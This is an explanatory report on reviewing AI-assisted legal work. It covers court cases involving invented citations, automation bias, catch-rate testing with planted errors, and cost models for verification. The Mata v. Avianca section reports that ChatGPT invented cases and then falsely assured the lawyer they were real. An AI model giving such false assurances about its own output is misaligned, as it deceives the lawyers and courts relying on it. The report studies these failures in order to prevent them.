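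The reviewer can reasonably stop a fresh search when new search terms and new sources keep leading to authorities they have already read, though this doesn't prove that nothing is missing. For Pell Street, the search cannot save the claim on this ground, but it lets the firm advise the client honestly and look for other arguments before the landlord's lawyers cite § 97.

### Checking a deposition summary against the transcript

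Comparing facts with the file takes longest when the file contains a deposition, which can run to hundreds of pages. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* describes a prototype that does part of this comparison.

A language model first lists the facts in the transcript, each as a self-contained sentence with page and line numbers. The software then compares an AI-written summary with this list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. It also rates each citation in the summary for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency. In one example, a summary states that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited lines support the amount but do not mention life insurance, so the software marks the citation as insufficient.

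The reviewer can click on a fact to open the matching lines of testimony. Only the reviewer makes corrections. A second screen places two summaries side by side and shows which facts appear in both, in only one, or in neither. This helps a lawyer choose between a short summary and a detailed one without searching for the differences by eye.

The researchers set up the prototype with nine public transcripts from civil cases, averaging about 3,760 lines each. They report no trial with lawyers and no figures on how often the software's marks were right. The paper therefore offers a promising design, but no evidence yet that reviewers who use it catch more errors. It cites earlier research in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. Those results don't show that the edited summaries were more accurate, and extra trust could do harm if the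 highlighting is wrong.

The list of facts can also be incomplete. If the model leaves out a witness's remark that Northgate accepted court papers for the landlord, the software won't report it as missing. A reviewer can check for omissions by choosing ten transcript pages at random, writing down the important facts on them, and looking for those facts in both the list and the summary.

In the prototype, one AI model writes the summaries and another model from the same company produces the ratings. Since the first well-known case of invented citations, lawyers have done a simpler version of this check by asking a chatbot whether its answer was true.

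### *Mata v. Avianca* and the chatbot's assurance

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, and Avianca argued that he was too late. His lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. As Restrepo and colleagues recount, ChatGPT supplied an invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, in which an appeals court had supposedly accepted that such a pause was possible.

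The lawyer who did the research had only partial access to federal decisions through his firm's subscription. He asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. The chatbot answered that it was, and that the cases it had provided were in reputable legal databases. A colleague then signed the brief without checking the cases.

The brief cited at least six invented decisions, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

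In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and misled the court after others raised the problem. The lawyers could have discovered that the opinions were fake at step 3 by visiting a law library.

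ChatGPT's assurance was worthless as evidence because the same process had generated the case. In 2023 a lawyer might have mistaken the chatbot for a search engine, but courts now give that excuse little weight.

### Why a second model is weaker than a source

Asking a different model to check a citation is better than asking the same one, but still a poor substitute for opening the source. The lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, found cases through an internet search and then put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases in the brief, 14 did not exist, and others had misattributed quotations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

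When the court asked him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and his next brief cited another nonexistent case. In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost the case without a decision on its merits. On 9 October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

One case can't show how well AI review works in general, and it is unclear which tools he used or what he asked them to do. But there is good reason to expect AI review to miss errors, because different models learn from much of the same text, so an invented case that looks plausible to one may look plausible to another.

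Suppose a brief contains ten wrong citations, and a second model checking it normally misses one error in five. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, about two errors will remain. Now suppose both models wrongly accept five of the ten. The second model will also miss about one of the other five, so about six errors will remain. The reviewer can't tell the two cases apart, because the second model approves most of the brief in both.

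A database lookup can also fail, for example because the collection has a gap or the reviewer mistypes a number. But those failures don't depend on how convincing an invented case sounds, so the lookup is a stronger check, even though it takes longer.

Giving the second model access to a legal database helps because it can then open the source. But it can still misread what it finds, and the best citation checker that Liu and colleagues tested missed some errors even with this access.

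A second model is more useful for suggesting what to look up. Haddad could ask one to argue that the client sued too late. If it mentions § 97, she can read the section and confirm that it applies. If it invents an exception, she loses a few minutes looking for it. But if it finds no problem, she has learned very little and still needs to search.

### *Ayinde* and later English cases

The leading English decision on invented citations is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A barrister acting for a man who needed emergency housing cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using generative AI for her research, but accepted that she might have relied on AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were.

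The High Court heard the matter together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, in which 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had used AI for the research, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court held that lawyers must check legal research done with AI against authoritative sources before relying on it. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings.

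The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* filed an AI tool's mistakes without having used the tool, which shows why a reviewer should check authorities regardless of who supplied them.

An ordinary internet search seems to have caused a similar error in autumn 2026, when a senior prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to a search, according to a report quoted by the blogger guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. So a lawyer who honestly believes no AI was involved can still have an AI-generated case in the draft.

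In February 2025, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three British cases involving AI hallucinations or fake citations. By October 2026, his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100, including suspected and disputed cases. He provisionally classifies 64% as involving people or companies without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or law firm staff. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors.

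### Sanctions in autumn 2026

American courts responded very differently to similar errors in October and November 2026. In *Mercante*, the defence lawyer admitted that he had used AI to find cases and filed them without checking them. On 2 October Judge Margo Brodie found that he had broken Rule 11 but did not sanction him. A magistrate judge had already warned him that any future miscitation would bring sanctions, and Rule 11 leaves the choice of punishment to the court.

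On 10 November, a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to reconsider sanctions against a California lawyer whose briefs contained fictitious and inaccurate citations. The sanctions required the lawyer to pay attorney fees and leave the case (Muyskens, 2026, *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations*).

Courts also differ on local counsel who sign or file another lawyer's work. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports. In *Withers*, the judge sanctioned both local counsel.

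In June 2026 a federal appeals court instructed lawyers who find a false citation in a filed document to tell the court and the other side immediately and to disclose the source of the error, Vaquill AI reports. The court also wrote that two lawyers might have received lighter sanctions if they had admitted using AI when they first tried to correct their filing.

Judges make these errors too. In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order temporarily blocking state restrictions on teaching about diversity in public schools. A law clerk had used generative AI, and the order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, misidentified parties and included invented legislative text. It also relied on declarations from people who did not exist, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). Comparing the order with the case file, as in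 step 7, would have exposed the wrong parties and the invented witnesses.

The judge called the errors clerical and said the draft should never have entered the court record. On 22 October, the appeals court set aside the later injunction in the case and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. No opponent reviews a judge's draft before it takes effect, so internal review matters more for a judge's draft than for a brief.

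### What the hallucination database counts

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. An entry is normally a decision in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI system invented. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

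Vaquill AI analysed the 1,492 American entries in the October version of the database. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587, with a small overlap. The database recorded a professional sanction in only 116 of the lawyer entries, so its total is not a count of sanctioned lawyers.

The total is not an error rate either. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, that a judge ignored, or that appeared in advice and contracts no court saw. The number of AI-assisted filings is also unknown, though probably large. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Charlotin thinks there are not that many hallucination cases, all things considered.

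The number of cases per quarter has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November the fourth quarter had 117. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, which is plausible. But the recent figures are incomplete, so the true decline is likely to be smaller than it looks. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but listed only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been decisions from earlier quarters.

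The cases also reveal more about some errors than others. The company LawDistrict separately analyzed 3,609 documented errors and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Almost none, then, were missing authorities. If Pell Street had filed the unchecked memo's argument, the citation to *Sarn v. Holloway Court* might have put the case on Charlotin's list. If Haddad had corrected only the visible errors, the landlord's lawyers would probably have cited § 97 and won, and the court would have had no reason to mention AI.

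## Why reviewers miss errors and how to measure it

Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output, is hard for supervisors to see because approving a faulty memo looks the same as approving a sound one. The most useful measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer detects. Williams considers it the most critical quantity in reviewing AI output. Researchers have measured it for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics, but very little in legal work.

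### Why a wrong answer is easy to accept

Readers often treat good writing as a sign of good reasoning. This works fairly well for human work, since a lawyer who writes a clear memo has usually understood the subject. But a language model writes just as clearly when it gets the law wrong. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* that this fluent, human-like text encourages lawyers and judges to rely on it too much. The article reviews other work and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

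Reviewers also anchor on the first answer they see, which influences their later judgment even if it is arbitrary. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, cites a laboratory experiment by Holger Spamann and colleagues in which an arbitrary number affected judges' sentences at least as much as precedent did. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists other experiments that found anchoring in jurors and professional judges. A memo that begins "the client sued in time" could anchor a reviewer in the same way.

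People search less carefully when they expect to find nothing. If 2% of a tool's outputs contain an error, a reviewer will read an average of 50 outputs for each one with an error. The other 49 checks may come to seem pointless. Bauer argues that people therefore become less able to oversee a system when the system is good.

Time pressure makes all of this worse. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request for judgment in a debt collection case. In that time they have to check more than a dozen legal requirements against a file that averages about 55 pages, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each requirement.

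Finally, a reviewer may feel that the tool shares responsibility for the result. Each of the three lawyers on the Louisiana brief could assume that a colleague had checked the citations, and a reviewer can make the same assumption about software. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for an employee to defer to the machine.

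### A trial of default judgment review

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative legal experiment on these questions. A court grants a default judgment when the defendant does not respond to a claim. Only 6% of defendants respond in Los Angeles debt collection cases, so the court's own review is often the only check on the creditor.

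The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed twelve cases against seven requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued within the four-year time limit, and had up to ten minutes per case. The assistant recommended an answer for each part of a requirement, with a short explanation and quotations that the student could open in the original file. Three law students independently annotated each case, and the researchers treated the majority view as the correct answer.

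Students with the assistant were more accurate by 5.3 percentage points and about 26% faster. They also caught more of the defects in the creditors' filings overall, though not on every requirement:

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and suing in time | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 18 | 61% | 94% |
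| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Who has owned the debt since then | 6 | 50% | 50% |

These percentages imply that students caught 67 of the 89 defects without AI and 75 with it. Some of the differences are only one or two cases, so the totals are more informative than any single row.

Catching a defect in a filing differs from catching a mistake by the AI. Worledge and colleagues report that students using an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes but followed some of its wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. They still gained more from following its correct recommendations than they lost from following the wrong ones.

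Students who reviewed the assistant's recommendations were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six requirements and two points less accurate on the seventh. The researchers did not show that the overall advantage was statistically significant. If the students corrected most of the AI's mistakes but improved its accuracy so little, they must also have overruled many correct recommendations. A test of reviewers therefore has to count the correct recommendations they reject as well as the errors they catch.

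The students had an explicit checklist and more time than court staff, but less experience. The trial is good evidence that an assistant with checkable quotations can help on a well-defined task. It is much weaker evidence that one would help with a research memo, where the reviewer has no list of seven things to look for.

### Other trials with law students

Four professors at the University of Minnesota, including Daniel Schwarcz, tested whether people who use AI to read legal material understand it less well. About 100 upper-level students took part, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. They had up to 75 minutes to summarise the law in five sources on an unfamiliar subject. One group worked without AI, while the other used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and was told to check its output against the sources.

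Next, both groups answered six multiple-choice questions and applied the law to new facts, all without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with AI.

The AI group's summaries were 50–70% better. The group also did better on the new facts, although the researchers had predicted it would do worse. In the American Arbitration Association interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that this advantage disappears once the analysis accounts for the quality of the first summaries. He concludes that the AI helped students understand the rules and that they retained this understanding.

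A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that the time limit had forced the unaided group to read in a hurry. One of the researchers replied that the sources filled only 12 pages and that this group used about 69 of its 75 minutes on average. That doesn't settle the question, because the average would also be close to the limit if many students had run short of time. But lawyers often work in a hurry too, so the result may still apply to them.

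The revision stage is closest to oversight, since students had to decide which of the AI's changes to accept. Weaker memos tended to improve, while strong ones often got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students deferred to changes that subtly altered their meaning, but he calls this speculation. No group revised without AI, so part of the pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move towards the average on a second measurement. The researchers advise against using AI "under artificially tight time constraints or when cognitively fatigued", as quoted in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*.

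Schwarcz's earlier trials mainly measured speed and quality. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that plans its answer before giving it, and Vincent, a legal research product. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), each of 127 students did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. Grades for finished work can't provide a catch rate, which also requires a count of the errors each tool showed the students.

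### Judges who receive algorithmic advice

Most evidence on judges concerns numerical predictions, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, rather than text written by a language model. Conzo (2026), in *Your Honor*, describes a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which algorithmic advice did not always improve US judges' decisions. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite another study, in which only about 10% of judges outperformed a tool that predicts reoffending. A judge who often overrules such a tool may therefore be replacing its predictions with less accurate ones.

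John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li observed judges at a court in Shenzhen, China, who decided a case and then asked a language model to write the reasons. They warn that judges can easily overlook errors in reasons that support a decision they have already made. The cause is probably confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Anchoring can't explain this, since the judges decided before reading the model's reasons.

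Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman also suspect that judges will turn to language models mostly in hard cases, where the models may be more likely to fail. They have not tested this, but it fits the best-known American example. Judge Kevin Newsom puzzled for hours over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" before he consulted chatbots about it.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

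Medicine has a figure for the share of reviewers' errors that automation bias causes, but law seems to have none. Bauer reports a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Wang and colleagues attributed 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance to automation bias. Each clinician worked both with and without AI, so the researchers could find cases in which someone was right alone but wrong with AI.

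The 45.5% is a share of errors, not of diagnoses. If the clinicians had made 20 errors in 200 diagnoses with AI, automation bias would have caused about nine of them, and the clinicians might have made more than 20 errors without AI. The figure is also a poor guide to how often lawyers miss invented citations, because a citation is much easier to check than a scan.

Spatola found that, over time, people relied more on AI systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. This reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. His summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect but not an estimate of its size. For a law firm, the finding suggests that reviewers who do well in their first month with a tool may not still be alert a year later.

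### When explanations increase over-reliance

Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which adding an explanation in ordinary prose to an AI answer made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. One plausible reason is that a fluent explanation seems to add support even when it only restates the answer.

The more promising explanations give the user evidence to check. Suppose Haddad reads in a tool's answer that the clock stops only for absences of more than 30 days "because the legislature wanted to exclude short trips". That claim sounds sensible, and she has no quick way to test it. If the tool instead shows her the text of § 218 with its date, she can compare it with the current code and find that the minimum is now 90 days.

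Even checkable evidence helps only if reviewers use it. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when engaging with them is easier than doing the task unaided and users have an incentive to scrutinise the output. A quotation from a short statute meets the first condition, but a link to a forty-page decision may not. A reviewer with three minutes left will probably trust the link without opening it.

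### Measures that help

The best-supported safeguard is for reviewers to form their own judgment before they see the output. In two experiments, participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgment. Incorrect support reduced their accuracy, particularly when they received it first. This result supports Haddad's practice of writing a provisional view before she opens the output, although the participants were not lawyers reviewing memos.

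That practice protects against anchoring more than against confirmation bias. If Haddad's note says the client sued in time and the memo agrees, she could miss the same errors the judges in Shenzhen missed. She should also write down what would prove her wrong, and look for it when the memo agrees with her.

Reviewers usually have to explain a rejection but can accept with one click, so accepting is easier. Requiring written reasons for agreement addresses this imbalance. A reason is useful if it refers to something outside the output, such as "the current code requires 90 days and the landlord was away for 120". The evidence for this measure is indirect and comes mainly from the finding that incentives to scrutinise matter.

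The case for smaller batches also rests on indirect evidence about fatigue and time pressure. A firm can test whether smaller batches help by giving the same reviewers batches of ten and forty documents of similar difficulty and comparing their catch rates. If the rate falls towards the end of the larger batch, the point where it starts to fall is the firm's limit on batch size.

A checklist may also help. Worledge and colleagues think their checklist may have improved the unaided students' accuracy, though the extra time could also explain it. The format of the AI's help matters too. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI-written summaries, AI highlighting or no assistance. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither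 speed nor quality. Highlighting also keeps the full text in front of the reader.

Encountering a real error may also make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. These are self-reports, and people who check more are also more likely to find fabrications, so the survey can't show which came first.

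### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change. It is popular because software can calculate it automatically, but a low override rate, like a high acceptance rate, can result from either a good tool or an inattentive reviewer.

Suppose two reviewers each examine 200 memos and reject four, for an override rate of 2%. The first reviewer's tool made errors in four memos, and the reviewer caught them all. The second reviewer's tool made errors in 40, and the reviewer missed 36. Their catch rates are 100% and 10%, but they would look identical in a report that shows only overrides.

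The relationship is:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. The firm knows only the override rate and can't work out the other three from it. A high override rate is equally ambiguous, because it could result from a bad tool, a vigilant reviewer or one who rejects good work.

The Los Angeles court provides a real example, although its staff were reviewing creditors' requests and not AI output. Worledge and colleagues examined a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment. The court had rejected none of them on the requirements in the study, but six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment altogether, which only the independent audit revealed.

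Public confidence is no substitute for such an audit. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. They rated decisions by an algorithm as less fair than those by a human. Even minimal human review of the algorithm's recommendation closed this gap, though only partly among some groups. So an institution can gain much of the public credit for human oversight with very little actual review.

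### Testing a review with planted errors

A firm can measure its catch rate by putting known errors into documents and counting how many its reviewers find. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the bias is hard to prove when nobody knows the correct answer to compare a decision with. Planted errors avoid this problem because the person who planted them knows the correct answer.

At Pell Street Law, Ortega, the managing partner, runs the test on Haddad's reviews. She takes 200 AI-written memos from closed cases, so that a planted error can't reach a client or a court. An outside lawyer checks the memos thoroughly, including with a fresh search, and corrects any errors. The lawyer then plants one error in each of 40 memos and gives Ortega a sealed list of the planted errors.

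The planted errors should resemble those the tool makes. Ortega's best source is the firm's own error log, which includes the missing § 97. If she planted only absurd case names, Haddad would get a misleadingly high score. The test includes ten errors of each of four types, because a single total could hide a weakness in one type.

Over three months, Ortega mixes the memos into Haddad's ordinary work, with the usual sources and the usual time. Haddad knows that the firm runs such tests but not which memos belong to them. A catch counts only if she identifies the planted error, since she might reject a memo for some other reason. She finds 30 of the 40:

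| Planted error | Caught | Catch rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 10 of 10 | 100% | 72–100% |
| Misgrounded citation | 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
| Outdated rule | 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
| Missing authority | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| All | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60–86% |

The interval shows which long-run catch rates are reasonably compatible with the result. With a catch rate *p*, a number of planted errors *n*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson method calculates:

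centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 30 catches out of 40, the centre is 72.8% and the margin is 13.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 60% to 86%. For the invented cases, the simpler textbook formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, but ten catches don't prove that Haddad could never miss one. Testing more errors narrows the interval. At the same catch rate, 150 out of 200 would give about 69–80%.

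The formula assumes that catches are independent. If Ortega put all 40 errors into four memos and Haddad rushed one of them, she could miss ten at once, and the interval would understate the true uncertainty. That is why each memo contains only one error.

The total catch rate also depends on the mix of error types. If half the tool's real errors were missing authorities, a tenth were invented cases, and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, Haddad's expected catch rate would be 62%, not 75%. A firm should therefore look at the rate for each type before it uses the total to decide how much checking a task needs.

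Haddad wrongly rejects eight of the 160 untouched memos, a false alarm rate of 5%. Without these memos, she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. If she rejects 12% of memos in her ordinary work, Ortega can use the override formula to estimate that about 10% of the tool's memos contain an error. The estimate is rough because both rates are uncertain and depend on how closely the planted errors resemble the real ones.

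A catch rate does not show why a reviewer missed something. To find out whether the AI misled Haddad, Ortega could give another associate of similar skill the same questions without the memos. If that associate regularly found the authorities Haddad missed, automation bias would be a likely cause. If both missed them, the problem would more likely be a lack of knowledge or time, or the firm's research sources.

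These tests can make reviewers feel spied on. They work better if the firm announces them in advance, shows reviewers what they missed, and responds to a poor result by first examining the workload. Reviewers who fear punishment can protect themselves by rejecting too much, which would raise the false alarm rate. Reviewers who know about the tests may also be more alert than usual, so a one-off test probably overstates the ordinary catch rate. Regular tests reduce this problem because they become part of ordinary work.

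### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Reviewing AI work requires skills that lawyers have traditionally learned by doing the work themselves. If AI writes most first drafts, junior lawyers may never learn to notice a missing authority, and experienced ones may get out of practice. During the drafting of the AI Act, the European Parliament warned that people could miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills.

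There is very little evidence on whether this is happening in law. The Minnesota trial found the opposite over about three hours, but its participants already had at least a year of legal training, and a trial that short can't show the effects of years of use. Schwarcz says there are no data on long-term effects and still considers them the biggest risk. He is cautious about first-year students using AI before they have learned the core skills. Outside law, Spatola says his research suggests that people's ability to detect errors erodes as they adapt to highly automated work.

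A firm can run its own checks without waiting for a long-term study. Ortega can repeat the planted-error test every six months at the same difficulty, and have each lawyer research a few questions a year without AI. If Haddad's unaided work gets worse, she may be losing skill. If it stays good but she catches fewer of the planted errors, she has probably stopped checking the tool's answers carefully.

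## Deciding how much checking is enough

A lawyer who applied all nine steps to every AI-assisted email would probably lose more time than the tool saved. Under Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics guidance on generative AI, how much a lawyer should verify depends on the tool and the task. Less checking is acceptable if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". For example, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of some contracts against the originals and found them accurate doesn't necessarily have to reread every contract in a large set.

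The opinion gives no numbers. It leaves lawyers to work out how much testing justifies less checking, and how much less.

### The evidence a lawyer would need

Williams argues that Opinion 512 and New York's rules together in effect require appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A lawyer therefore needs to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how much harm a failure does, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Misspelled names may be more common than missing authorities, but they are harmless and easy to spot, while a missing authority can lose the case and nothing in the text points to it. A tool that makes a few serious errors can need more checking than one that makes many trivial ones.

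According to Williams, existing studies mostly measure how often particular tools fail at a single point in time, and don't grade the harm or measure how easily people detect the errors. The default judgment trial in Los Angeles is a partial exception, because it counted how many of the AI's mistakes the students caught, though only on one narrow task.

Williams finds that without this evidence, New York's courts and bar associations rely instead on procedures such as written policies, training and review duties. A guide for legal aid offices tells each office to establish its own error rates. Opinion 512 lets lawyers draw on specialists, but the specialists have no settled body of evidence either. One New York judge improvised experiments to test an AI tool's reliability while deciding a case.

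Checking procedures still have some value without evidence of the tool's reliability. Looking up every cited case, for example, exposes invented ones whatever the tool's error rate. Evidence matters most when a lawyer wants to check less. Williams points out that without it, the lawyer must either verify everything or accept a significant risk.

If a lawyer can check something independently at little cost, Williams considers her obliged to do so. When checking is costly, he lists five options:

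- decline the task
- do the task without the tool
- split the task, and use the tool only for parts that it reliably does well and that she can check
- use the tool and verify everything, even if this means redoing the work
- verify what she can, accept the remaining risk, and sign

Splitting the task often seems best. For the memo on the leak, Pell Street could have used the tool to collect the dates from the client's file and left Haddad to research whether anything had stopped the time limit from running. The last option is tempting near a deadline, and Williams warns that some of the five options may still expose the lawyer to liability. Where a New York judge has adopted the model rule, the lawyer must check that a cited case exists.

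### A model of costs and benefits

A simple formula can help a lawyer choose among these options:

net value = time saved − cost of checking − expected loss from errors that survive

The expected loss is the chance that at least one error survives the check, multiplied by the average loss when that happens. The average includes errors that nobody notices and cause no loss, as well as the occasional error that leads to a sanction.

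Suppose Pell Street uses AI to draft a brief with 30 citations. All of these figures are assumptions:

- Writing the brief takes 12 hours by hand and three with the tool, which saves nine.
- Checking each citation takes ten minutes, or five hours for all 30.
- An hour of a lawyer's time is worth $349, a rate that *Parthenon Law* (2026), a paper on a legal AI agent, takes from the software company Clio.
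- Each citation has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others.
- The reviewer catches 90% of the wrong citations.

The chance that all 30 citations are right is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, so the chance of at least one error is 79%. After the check, each citation still has a 0.5% chance of containing an error, so the chance that at least one error remains is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or 14%.

The nine hours are worth $3,141 and the check costs $1,745, which leaves $1,396 before any loss from errors. The result then depends on what a surviving error costs:

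| Average cost if an error survives | Net value without a check | Net value with a check |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,400 | $1,300 |
| $5,000 | −$800 | $700 |
| $20,000 | −$12,600 | −$1,400 |

The check pays for itself once the average cost exceeds about $2,700. Above about $10,000, the firm would do better to write the brief by hand than to use the tool, even with the check.

That comparison assumes that a brief written by hand contains no errors. If it had a 5% chance of an equally costly error, the tool would add only nine percentage points of risk, and the break-even cost would rise to about $15,600. Slower checking makes the tool less worthwhile. If a surviving error costs $5,000, the tool is no longer worth using once each citation takes more than 14 minutes to check. Even if errors cost nothing, the limit is 18 minutes, because checking then uses up all nine hours.

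A better tool doesn't necessarily reduce the risk that an error survives review. If only 1% of citations were wrong and the reviewer still caught 90% of the errors, that risk would fall from 14% to 3%. But people search less carefully when errors are rare. If the reviewer caught only half of them, the risk would return to 14%. A firm therefore needs to measure its catch rate with planted errors after changing tools.

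The assumption that errors are independent also matters. If the tool answers the wrong question, many citations may be wrong at once. At the same average error rate, errors would then be concentrated in fewer briefs.

The example also leaves out the risk that the brief omits an important decision. Suppose this is a separate 10% risk. The total risk after the citation check is 23%, and checking the same citations again would do little to catch an omission. Haddad should spend her next hour on a fresh search for relevant decisions. In general, a reviewer should put each extra hour where it reduces the expected loss most, and stop when another hour would reduce it by less than the hour costs.

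A firm can use this calculation to justify extra checking, but not to check less than its professional duties require. The calculation also counts only the firm's own losses. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) points out that each defective filing adds work for an overburdened court, because someone has to check the citations and the judge may have to hold a hearing. This burden could grow even if the tools improve. Liu and colleagues expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings, and therefore the total amount of checking.

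### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible because gains in efficiency bring a correspondingly greater need to verify its output manually. He says the output needs such thorough checking because the models have no built-in connection to facts and users cannot see how they reach an answer. Lawyers also owe strict duties of honesty to the court.

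His formula for net value subtracts the cost of verification from the gain in efficiency. It has no separate term for errors that verification misses, perhaps because he expects lawyers to verify exhaustively. In the Pell Street example, a second reviewer who caught 90% of the errors the first one missed would reduce the remaining risk from 14% to about 1.5%. But two full checks take ten hours, an hour more than the tool saved.

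Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, calls the paradox a hypothesis, has not measured it, and accepts that the technology can be useful in some contexts. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* supports him with an example in which AI does ten hours' worth of research and produces 25 citations that might take eight hours to check. That is about 19 minutes per citation, just over the limit at which Pell Street's tool stops being worthwhile. These figures are the columnists' guess, though, and at ten minutes per citation the check would take only about four hours.

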